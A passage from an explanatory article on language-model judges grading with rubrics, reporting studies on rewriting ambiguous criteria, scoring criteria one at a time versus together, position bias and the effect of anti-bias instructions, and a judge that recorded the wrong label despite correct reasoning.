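| Other sub-criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed parts raised agreement between judges by 0.069, and rewriting arbitrary parts in the control didn't have the same effect. Agreement with experts changed by −0.007 (confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On a set of medical conversations and a set of chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that the researchers had set in advance.

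The rewriting closed a gap, but the language model had no information about which interpretation the experts had used. Suppose a criterion rewards summaries that include "the important details". Some judges count names and dates as important, and others count only the main events. If the rewritten criterion specifies names and dates, all five judges will agree, even if the experts cared only about the main events. The researchers therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. Three of the five judges and the model that rewrote the criteria were Claude models, so this panel may also have reached a shared interpretation more easily than others would.

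### One criterion at a time

Asking about one criterion at a time may help when a judge's default affects every score, as it probably did in Feuer and colleagues' audit. The format can change a score. In one of Padolsey's tests, a model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when clarity was the only criterion, but 4 out of 5 when it also scored the argument on other criteria.

It isn't clear that scoring criteria separately is more accurate than scoring them together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three recent language models on 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human labels. The models judged one criterion per request, then the whole rubric at once, with the criteria worded identically in both runs. The comparison also included two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted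 answer and write no explanation.

Individual figures changed between the two formats, but the main results didn't. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. The gap was largest on chatbot replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset, where agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 with the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When judging essays by language learners one criterion at a time, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same grade as the human label 14.1% of the time, while human raters matched the average of the other raters 51.4% of the time.

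More reasoning effort and the companies' more expensive models didn't change this pattern either, so a weak judge probably isn't the main cause. The judges generally gave lower grades than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria don't mention, such as being lenient with learners. If so, changing the format of the criteria wouldn't help, because the conventions would still be missing. But the grades would look much the same if all of the judges shared a default toward strictness.

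Perplexity's Decider, a decision model, matched 47.1% of the essay grades using the same criteria. It may have learned the missing convention in training, or it may be less strict by default.

### Telling a judge to avoid a bias

The simplest way to counter a judge's strong default is to tell it to ignore that default, but this can make the default stronger. Padolsey reports that judges in his tests chose the second of two responses about 61% of the time when the labels were "Response A" and "Response B". With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to "avoid any position biases" increased the preference for the second response by more than 5 percentage points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels. He gives no margins of error, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

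The principle against self-praise in Sun and colleagues' experiment worked much better than Padolsey's instruction about position, possibly because it describes something the reward model can find in a response. An instruction about position doesn't describe anything in the response. The reward model had also been trained to apply prohibitions, whereas Padolsey's judges were general-purpose models. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1, which are also general-purpose models, failed to follow the instruction about length in the test with padded lists.

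A developer can correct for position bias without relying on the judge to follow instructions by running each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Sun and colleagues did for their training labels. Giving the options neutral names, such as "ID_123", reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points in Padolsey's tests but often left a clear preference.

### When the judge misapplies a clear rule

Some errors remain even when the text is clear and the judge has no reason to resist it. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes one found while checking its judges. A medical criterion required the judge to fail any response that asked the user for more information, and to record a failure as "false". Given a response that consisted only of such questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail but recorded "true". GPT-6 Luna also passed the response, without giving an explanation.

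Claude Haiku 4.5 had already reached the right conclusion, so a stronger rule or a clearer priority would not fix this mistake. A developer could instead reword the criterion so that "true" always means the response did what it should. A more capable judge, or one that reasons before answering, may also make fewer such errors, since reasoning reduced errors for the judges that picked winners against an explicit rule. If nobody reads the explanation, the wrong label looks like one from a judge that prefers responses with follow-up questions.
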